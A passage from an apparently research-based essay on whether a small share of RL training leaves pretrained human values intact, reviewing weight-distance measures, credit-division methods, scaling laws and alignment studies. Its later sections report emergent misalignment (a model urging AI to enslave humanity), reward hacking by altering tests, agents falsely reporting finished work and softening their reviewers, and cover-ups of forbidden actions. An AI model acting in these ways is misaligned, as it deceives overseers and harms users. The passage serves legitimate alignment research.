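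### Distance between weights

The weights seem to offer a simpler ruler. Write each model's weights as a list of numbers, subtract one list from another, and compute the length of the difference in the usual way, by squaring, adding and taking the square root. With θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ as the random, base and final weights, the ratio would be

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖.

Both terms of the ratio measure the same attribute, and zero means no movement, but the ratio depends on arbitrary choices about how to describe the network. Consider a small piece of a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v. Only the product of w and v affects the output, so w = 1 and v = 1 gives the same network as w = 10 and v = 0.1, although the two settings are about 9 units apart. Now suppose RL raises the product from 1 to 1.1 by changing v. This changes v by 0.1 in the first version and by only 0.01 in the second,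 even though the two versions behave the same as each other both before and after RL. Language models contain many pairs of weight matrices that engineers could rescale against each other in this way without changing any output.

The order of neurons, the small units that make up each layer, is also arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not what it computes, so two networks can behave identically and still be far apart in weights. This is mainly a problem for comparing models that started from different random weights, since RL's tiny updates are unlikely to reorder neurons.

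Weight distance has a definite value if both stages are measured in the form in which the developer trained the model, but it is still a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of a model choosing the first of two replies equal one weight multiplied by a signal of strength 100. If the weight moves from −0.02 to +0.02, the log-odds go from −2 to +2 and the probability of the first reply rises from 12% to 88%. A weight that multiplies a signal of zero could change by any amount with no effect. In their experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes that caused no forgetting and small ones that did.

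### What RL does to the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the published weights of ten models before and after RL. They defined RL broadly, including several methods that learn from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. By that standard, RL changed only about 5–30% of the weights, including 14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SFT changed 85–94% in the models they checked.

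The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers and matrices. The changes within each matrix spanned almost as many independent directions as the matrix allows, unlike the 13-number adjustment of Morris and colleagues. In one model, 20% of the weights changed consistently, 72% never changed, and 8% received updates that cancelled out, so the net change in weights leaves out some of the training.

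Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same models, with equal or better test scores. They attribute the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, and found that KL penalties made little difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. An update of 0.000003, DeepSeek's learning rate for RL, is a twentieth of that gap, so rounding erases it if the software stores the weights only in bfloat16. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but RL had changed nearly all the weights a little. That undermines the idea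 that RL acts on a small subnetwork. The contrast with SFT largely remains, since rounding would have hidden tiny SFT updates as well. RL's updates to most weights are evidently much smaller than SFT's.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) examines the direction of the weight changes. One can break any weight matrix down into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest directions account for most of what the matrix does to a typical input. RLVR left the strengths almost unchanged and rotated the strongest directions only slightly. The same held for models trained by RL from human feedback and for models trained by RL as agents that use tools over several turns, though the paper's charts for agents show only one example matrix. If the strongest directions carry much of what pretraining built, this is some evidence that the human prior survives RL. But nobody has shown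 that a disposition such as honesty lies in those directions, and RL evidently changes behaviour a good deal while barely changing them.

For DeepSeek's models, the learning rates roughly indicate how far the weights could have moved. Common optimizers scale each update so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate. The learning rates summed over all updates, about 45 for pretraining and 0.031 for the R1-Zero run, are therefore approximate ceilings on any weight's movement, and their ratio is again 0.07%. A weight would reach the ceiling only if every update moved it in the same direction. If the directions were random, the expected movement would be the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates, which is about 0.1 for pretraining and 0.0003 for RL, a ratio of 0.3%.

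Neither percentage is a limit on the true ratio, because dividing one upper bound by another doesn't produce an upper bound. The figure of 45 is far too high as an estimate of actual movement, since most weights in a large model stay well below 0.1. If RL's upper bound is closer to the truth than pretraining's, the true ratio is higher than 0.07%. Another method is to count changed weights. Pretraining presumably changed almost every weight by more than 0.00001 and RL changed 14% of them, so by that count RL's movement was about 14% of pretraining's. These ratios for one model differ by a factor of 200, although all the methods used to calculate them are reasonable ways to describe movement in the weights.

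### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about perplexity, a measure that pretraining affects and reinforcement learning doesn't. Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 2³, or 8, because it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

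OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as a shared measure for limits on superintelligence. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where to set the first limit.

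Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

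Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training, because perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's chart. He notes that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the early figures.

Pachocki had anticipated the objection and listed advances outside pretraining among four difficulties, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They would still welcome a limit as one part of a wider agreement, but they worry that companies could manipulate the perplexity figure. A model that never writes the letter "Z" could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Kaplan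 shares this worry and adds that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's comparison is about capability, but it has a parallel for human character. The base model's loss puts RL's contribution to any model at exactly zero, however much RL the company did. RL's contribution is substantial when measured by the gain in capability score from GPT-4o to o1, but almost none of that gain shows up in the loss, so someone who knew only the loss couldn't tell the two models apart.

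A company could instead measure the finished model's loss on the same human text. Suppose the loss is 16.6 bits per token for the random network, 3.0 for the base model and 3.2 after RL. Pretraining lowered the loss by 13.6 bits and RL raised it by 0.2, reversing about 1.5% of the improvement. Unlike the distances between successive models, these changes always add up to the total change, because each is the difference between two losses on the same text. They also measure movement towards and away from human text, which is close to what the ratio argument assumes.

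The choice of text still affects the result, and loss can rise even if the model's values haven't changed. For example, a model trained as an assistant may predict an answer after a question where a web page would have continued with another question, which raises its loss. The opposite error, missing a change in values because loss stayed the same, is more worrying. A model can predict a swindler's letters and an honest person's equally well, so its loss doesn't show which of the two it will imitate when it generates its own text.

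## Dividing credit when one stage depends on the other

A company can know how much compute each stage used and how much each stage changed the model without knowing how much of the finished model's behaviour is due to each stage. Biologists have long argued over the same problem with genes and environment, and their arguments are useful for deciding when dividing credit makes sense.

### Bricks and mortar

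In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) describes two ways for two men to share the work of building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man prepares the mortar and only the other lays bricks, Lewontin thinks it makes no sense to compare their contributions by setting the volume of mortar against the volume of bricks. The comparison fails even though both volumes are in litres, because a man with only mortar would build nothing, while two bricklayers working separately would each build part of a wall. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single outcome, nobody can say how much of it each cause produced.

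The philosopher Elliott Sober refined this point in 1988 by separating the question of how much each cause contributed to an outcome from the question of how much difference a change in one cause would make. Physicists can answer both when gravity and an electric field act on the same particle, because each force produces its own acceleration and the accelerations add up. For a plant's height, usually only the second question has an answer. Suppose one variety of maize grows to 150 cm without fertilizer and 170 cm with it, and another grows to 180 cm and 200 cm. Fertilizer adds 20 cm in both varieties, so variety and fertilizer don't interact over this range. But we still can't say how many of the 200 cm came from the plant's genes, because genes with no environment would produce no plant.

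Scientists often avoid the problem by studying variation. They measure what proportion of the differences in height within a population is associated with genetic differences, and call it heritability. Lewontin objects that the result depends on which genes and environments the population contains. The same is true of language models. If ten models share a base model and differ only in their RL, then RL accounts for all the systematic variation in their honesty. Pretraining accounts for all of it if the base models differ and the RL is identical. Neither result measures how strongly pretraining or RL can affect honesty in general.

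When one cause accounts for most of the variation, changing the other can still have a large effect. Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely in a new environment, as happens when doctors find a treatment for an inherited metabolic disorder. Similarly, even if all the existing differences in honesty between models came from RL, a change in pretraining data might make every model more honest.

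Lewontin thinks scientists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. One of his charts plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the best chromosome at one temperature isn't the best at another. He accepts the analysis of variation only when the lines are parallel, because each cause then makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, and the analysis gives the right answer for any population. For language models, the corresponding table would list a behaviour for every combination of pretraining and RL.

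### Four ways to credit the same success

The smallest such table has four entries. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with these probabilities:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 0% | 0% |
| With pretraining | 0.1% | 90% |

One way to divide the 90 percentage points is to follow the order of training. Pretraining raises the success rate from 0% to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%, so RL gets 99.9% of the credit. If we count RL first instead, pretraining gets all the credit, because RL alone leaves the rate at 0% and adding pretraining raises it to 90%.

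The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners. The method considers every order in which the partners could have joined. In each order, a partner receives the amount by which the total rose when that partner joined, and the partner's Shapley value is the average over all the orders. Here there are two orders:

- Pretraining: (0.1 + 90) / 2 = 45.05 points
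- RL: (89.9 + 0) / 2 = 44.95 points

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four reasonable requirements. The credits add up to the total, partners who always make the same difference get the same credit, a partner who never makes a difference gets none, and a partner's credit for two ventures combined is the sum of their credits for each.

We can learn little about the model from the nearly equal split. Of the 90 points, 89.9 appear only when both stages are present, and the Shapley value divides such a joint gain equally. Each stage would get about half the credit no matter how long RL took.

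The split also depends on how many stages one counts. If midtraining is also indispensable, and one counts it separately from pretraining, each of the three stages gets about a third of the credit. RL's share then falls from a half to a third, although the model is the same.

The Shapley value also assumes that the total depends only on which partners have joined, not on their order, which is false for training. If a company did RL first and pretraining second, RL would achieve nothing and the result would be an ordinary base model with a success rate of about 0.1%. The calculation that gives pretraining all the credit therefore adds the stages in an order that no company could use for training.

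Under another rule, each stage's credit is the performance that would be lost without it. This is the rule that gave the builder and the renovator more combined credit than their house was worth. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect this way, as the finished model's performance minus what its performance would have been without that stage's updates. In the example, pretraining gets 90 points and RL gets 89.9.

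| Rule | Pretraining | RL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | 0.1 | 89.9 | 90 |
| Reverse order | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 45.05 | 44.95 | 90 |
| Loss without the stage | 90 | 89.9 | 179.9 |

These losses are still useful for deciding what to change. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognize blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They split the training into ten stages and estimated how much each had made the network rely on gender. When they retrained it without the two stages that had contributed most to this, it relied less on gender.

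Retraining a large model without one of its stages is expensive, so their method estimates the effect from a record of the original run. It approximates how the effect of each update carries through the later ones, then adds up the results. In a three-stage run on the celebrity photographs, these estimates correlated with actual retraining at 0.55 for the earliest stage and 0.84 for the last, although chest X-rays didn't show the same pattern. The error bound grows with the square of the size of a stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Pretraining comes first and makes the largest updates, so the method is least dependable there. Lewontin raised this problem for additive approximations in general, which describe a system only near the point where they are made.

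Rescaling the success rate also changes the shares. If success is measured in bits of selection, for example, RL gets about 3% of the credit when credit is assigned in the order of training. Some interactions disappear on a suitable scale, as when two causes that multiply each other's effects become additive after taking logarithms. This interaction can't disappear, because RL makes no difference without pretraining and a large difference with it, and no scale that preserves the order of the outcomes can make those two differences equal.

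### RL at different points in pretraining

The four success rates are invented, but researchers have filled in parts of the real table by applying the same RL to models with different amounts of pretraining. If the effects of the two stages were additive, RL would improve every model by the same amount.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and used RL to train copies saved along the way on grade-school maths problems. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A standard rule recommends roughly five times as much pretraining for a model of this size, so RL can work long before pretraining is complete.

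The 18% is a favourable result because, according to a companion post to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, the researchers ran RL on early copies with four random seeds and reported the best one. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some seeds led to large gains and others to almost none. The rewards during training looked nearly identical in a good run and a bad one, but only the good run improved on new problems. So at this stage, the amount that RL adds depends on the seed, even for a single model. The instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens.

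On harder, competition-style problems, RL helped less, so the researchers tried two changes to pretraining. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same text gave a better starting point, but RL improved the larger model no more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. Dividing credit in the order of training would assign that extra gain to RL, even though it came from changing the pretraining data.

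RL's effect also depends on whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before it. In the experiments, RL applied directly to a base model raised both the success rate on one attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. RL applied after SFT still raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 32.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that RL could reliably transfer a skill to an unfamiliar context only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that context. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* found that, among starting models trained in stages, the one that reasoned best before RL did not become the best model after it. A model's score just before RL is therefore an unreliable measure of what the earlier training contributed.

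*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of training in which the starting point still matters after unlimited RL. Some error remains, and longer SFT beforehand reduces it, though with diminishing returns.

### A task that needs both stages

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain one way the stages can depend on each other. They studied parity, the task of saying whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. This is very hard for neural networks to learn in a single step, because changing any one digit reverses the answer. It is easy when the model writes out its working. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1, where each entry depends only on the previous entry and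 the next digit.

The researchers assumed that the pretraining data already contains correct worked solutions, though they may be rare. A fraction p of their training examples showed the working, and the rest gave only the answer. Next-token prediction taught the model to imitate this mixture, so it wrote a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise gave a short answer that was right half the time. With p = 0.25, its accuracy when sampling was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

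When the model instead always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding), its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A worked solution begins by copying the first digit of the string, and a short answer matches that digit by chance half the time. Worked solutions that begin with that digit therefore make up a fraction p of the training data, and short answers that begin with it make up (1 − p)/2. The model continues with the working only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

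RL overcomes this barrier by rewarding correct answers. In the simplest version, the software keeps the model's correct attempts and trains the model on them. It keeps all the long attempts but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long solution double with each round. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises p to 0.4. That is above the threshold, so greedy decoding now gives the right answer every time. Starting from p = 0.01, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

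Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the whole solution. If the fraction of worked solutions in the data, p, is less than a third, a model that has only been pretrained performs at chance under greedy decoding. With RL after pretraining, the model learns the task in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string, as long as worked solutions aren't exponentially rare. The number of RL rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p.

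Their experiments with transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, agreed with the theory. With strings of 50 digits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy stayed near 50% after more than 10 million pretraining examples, then rose to 100% soon after the researchers switched to RL. RL sometimes failed if they switched too early. On strings of 11 or 12 digits, pretraining alone eventually succeeded, so RL only saved time.

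The same pattern appeared when models learned to multiply 5-digit numbers, where greedy accuracy could rise from about 0% to 100% during RL. With 7-digit numbers and worked solutions in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned to write out the steps in pretraining, so RL could not reinforce that method.

The parity model also shows that assigning credit in the order of training can be arbitrary. The finished model scores 50 percentage points above guessing. With greedy decoding, RL gets credit for all 50 points. With sampling, RL gets 37.5 and pretraining gets the other 12.5, a quarter of the total. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the method of picking tokens from the model's probabilities differs.

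### A joint scaling law

The most systematic measurements of the interaction come from chess. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published a formula that predicts a model's performance from its pretraining and its RL. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

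Their formula is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the proportion of puzzles that the model solves on one attempt. L is its pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute:

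g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data.

The gain from RL depends on how much pretraining came before it, because g multiplies the logarithm of RL compute and contains T. If g were constant, the contributions of pretraining and RL to the score would simply add up. Refitting the formula with one model size left out at a time gave values of b between 0.016 and 0.019, so ten times as much pretraining data adds nearly 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If one model gains 3 points per tenfold increase, a model of the same size with ten times the data should gain almost 5.

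Shen and colleagues fitted the law to 36 runs, using models of 20 million to 680 million weights and RL compute from about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. When they left out one run and predicted it from the rest, the error was typically about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model and predicted those from the smaller models' runs, the error was nearly 5 points, so the law may be less accurate for much larger models.

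The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain, which can't continue forever because scores can't exceed 100%. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models were already close to their limit, so RL improved them slowly. The smallest model's estimated limit ranged from 12% to 47%, and was higher when the model had received more pretraining.

Unlike ordinary language, chess has only 81 tokens and exact answers, but the researchers found a similar pattern in a language model of 1 billion weights that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after the same RL and improved faster during it. This result comes from one model in one subject, so it supports the general shape of the law more than its numbers.

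### Input mixes and exchange rates

Some ratios between pretraining and RL are still useful despite these interactions. A builder can know that mortar needs one part cement to four parts sand without knowing what share of the wall's strength came from the cement. Similarly, a developer can look for the split of a compute budget between pretraining and RL that gives the best score.

The best division depends on the exchange rate between the stages, meaning how much RL compute would replace a little pretraining compute without changing the score. Suppose an extra 10¹⁸ FLOP would raise the score by 0.2 points if used for pretraining and by 0.6 points if used for RL. Near that point, one FLOP of RL replaces three of pretraining, so the developer should shift compute towards RL. As RL's share grows, each extra FLOP of RL adds less to the score. The best mix is the one where another FLOP would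 raise the score equally in either stage, so the exchange rate there is one to one, whether RL gets 5% of the budget or 50%.

For chess, the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget. For the 20-million-weight model, Shen and colleagues measured a rise from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, the model is still a weak player and gains most from more pretraining. Once it is stronger, further pretraining brings diminishing returns, and RL becomes the better use of extra compute. A range of shares gave predicted scores within half a percentage point of the best, so the optimum isn't sharp.

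An exchange rate between pretraining and RL holds only near the point where it was measured. RL can't replace all of the pretraining, because RL on a language model with random weights achieves nothing. The rate also depends on which score is used. When Shen and colleagues measured the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, RL hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

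Even an ideal mix of pretraining and RL doesn't show how much each stage contributed. Suppose a model's score is P^0.8 × R^0.2, where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. With a budget of 100 units, the best mix is 80 units of pretraining and 20 of RL, which gives a score of about 61. If either stage is missing, the score is zero, so the Shapley value gives each stage half the credit. If credit is instead assigned in the order of training, RL gets all of it, because the score is still zero after pretraining.

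One method of dividing credit does give the same split as the compute shares. It increases both stages together in tiny steps, always with four units of pretraining to one of RL, and credits each small gain to the input that produced it. Pretraining then gets 80% of the credit and RL gets 20%. This is probably the best argument for using compute shares to divide credit, but it relies on a convenient formula and assumes that both stages grow together, while companies actually do most of their pretraining before RL begins.

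The best mix of pretraining and RL for solving puzzles is even weaker evidence of where a model's honesty came from. Suppose two companies each use 28% of their compute for RL, and both finished models admit their mistakes 90% of the time. One base model might already have done so 90% of the time, while RL raised the other's rate from 30%. The compute shares and finished behaviour are identical, so only testing the base models would reveal the difference.

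## Whether a small share of RL leaves human values in place

Even if every company agreed on a unit for measuring training, and one reported that RL made up 2% of its new model's training, the ratio argument would still depend on its last premise, that RL's share predicts how much of the human prior survives. Researchers can test this premise without agreeing on a unit, because some of the amounts of training they have studied are tiny by any measure.

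### A theorem about resistance

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers the best support for the premise. It argues that language models are elastic. Fine-tuning moves a model away from what it learned in pretraining, and a little more training lets it return. The effect should be stronger the more pretraining data there was relative to fine-tuning data.

Their theorem treats a model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs few bits to encode it. There are three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining; a smaller one, D₂, for alignment training; and a very small one, D₃, for some later disturbance. Let k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalized measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. If k is very large and l is very small, then

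dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

Θ means the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a billion of alignment training, k is 1,000. A small disturbance therefore changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiff spring less than the weak one.

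The assumptions are strong. All text consists of zeros and ones, the model learns the probability of every continuation up to a fixed depth, and those probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in every dataset. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption the theory's main weakness. The model also fits all three datasets at once, pooled in proportion to their sizes. This comes close to assuming the result, because the order of training then makes no difference and the datasets differ only in size.

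The theorem also contains an error. Ji and colleagues state that γ₁ and γ₂ both rise as D₃ grows, but their own assumptions rule this out. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that the three datasets give to a continuation, scaled to average 1. The pooled model gives that continuation X = (kx₁ + x₂ + lx₃) / (k + 1 + l), and each γ is the average of x log X for its dataset. At l = 0, the slopes are

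dγ₁/dl = E[x₁x₃ / (kx₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

dγ₂/dl = E[x₂x₃ / (kx₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1).

Adding k times the first slope to the second gives E[x₃] − 1, which is zero. So dγ₂/dl = −k × dγ₁/dl, and the two fits move in opposite directions. The proof replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, which drops a term as large as the answer. The factor of k remains, so the fit to the larger dataset is still steadier, but the theorem can't show that a disturbance makes a model forget its alignment training.

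The experiments are better evidence. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three copies of each at different points in training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. The second, which moves a model back towards its base, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different target texts, so part of the gap may only reflect how predictable each text is.

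In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. Models that had received more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when models trained on negative reviews were switched to positive ones.

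Ji and colleagues used SFT and, in some runs, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither method is RL with rollouts. Elasticity also concerns what happens when training continues in a new direction. If a company finishes an RL run and releases the model without further training, the effects of RL would be fully present in the released model even if they were easy to undo. And in the experiment with safe conversations, the models quickly lost their safe behaviour.

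### Pretraining text that outlasts later training

Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence that dispositions from pretraining can last. They compared an ordinary base model with one whose training included added documents about well-behaved AI, using 4,174 scenarios that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions related to the added documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the other model 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The researchers then gave both models the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

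This supports the idea that later training leaves the human prior in place, but it doesn't support judging the influence of training data by its share. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Timing also mattered, which a theory that pools all the data by size can't explain. A tenth as many documents, added in the last 1% of base-model training, had nearly the same effect after post-training as documents spread throughout (15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%).

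Post-training can reverse the effect of pretraining data. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

They did not test RLVR, but researchers at OpenAI did in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on none. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

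On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three versions still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the earlier study. In realistic conversations and in tasks with tools, the effects of the good and bad documents did not differ consistently. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. The researchers note that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Even so, RLVR may remove a disposition that remains after SFT and DPO.

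Another result from the same study counts against the ratio argument. The models' behaviour improved as RL went on in every conversational test except one about blackmail, although the rewards were only for reasoning tasks. If more RL always reduced whatever makes models behave well, their behaviour on those tests should have got worse.

### A few thousand examples of bad code

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from a very small amount of training. In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few thousand examples to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original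 model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and at other times it gave violent or harmful advice.

The experimenters call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in their controls, which were models fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

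Even 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would total 6 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Under the crude rule f(s) = 1 − s, such a model would keep more than 99.9999% of its human prior. The experiment used SFT, so it doesn't show what RL does. But if a millionth of the training can change a model's answers to a fifth of these questions, a small share of training doesn't guarantee that a model's values stay the same.

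Extra pretraining on good examples doesn't seem to protect a model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this with their documents about well-behaved AI and found no protective effect.

### Choosing among characters the model already knows

A defender of the human prior can reply that fine-tuning only selected a malicious character the model had already learned from human text, because a few thousand examples are far too few to build one from nothing.

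Marks and colleagues use their persona selection model to explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code without saying so is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples makes those traits more likely in the Assistant persona. The same mechanism can have harmless results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

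A small calculation shows why so few examples might be enough. Suppose that a base model expects one assistant in 1,000 to be malicious, and that each insecure example is 1.002 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a benign one. If the model updated its expectations by Bayes' rule, the odds of malice after n examples would be

1.002ⁿ / 999.

The odds reach 1 to 1 after about 3,500 examples. If pretraining had made malicious assistants a hundred times rarer, it would take about 5,800, only 2,300 more. The figure of 1.002 is invented, and real training follows Bayes' rule only loosely. But if training selects among characters in anything like this way, the number of examples it needs depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, and the size of pretraining matters only by changing those odds.

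The calculation also fits the controls. If the user asks for insecure code, a benign assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one. The factor is then 1 instead of 1.002, and no number of examples changes the odds. Researchers apply this in a remedy called inoculation prompting, rewriting the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code with such prompts does not become broadly misaligned. The amount of training is essentially the same with or without these prompts, so it can't explain the difference in outcome.

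Some evidence from inside the networks supports this account. Researchers have found patterns of activity that represent sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm when a model reads human text, and when they artificially add one of these patterns, the Assistant shows the same trait. However, according to Nature Asia's English summary of the *Nature* paper, it is still unclear how the misbehaviour spreads between tasks, so selection among characters is the leading explanation but is not established.

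### Cheating during RL

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, is the nearest thing in RL to insecure code. For example, a model might alter a test so that a broken program passes. Nobody has to supply examples of this, because RL reinforces the cheating whenever it earns a reward.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's production RL can lead to broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues cite that study as a demonstration that emergent misalignment occurs in realistic post-training. The study matters more to the ratio argument than the insecure-code experiment because it links the same kind of spread to RL itself. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, can also reduce the spread in this case.

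People who use current models see milder forms of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI agents whose reports persuade reviewers that they finished work they had not finished. This sometimes happened even when an AI reviewer had been told to look for that exact form of cheating. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced softer reviews. The author tentatively attributes this to a general habit, learned in training, of downplaying problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists more serious conduct, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, by Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems.

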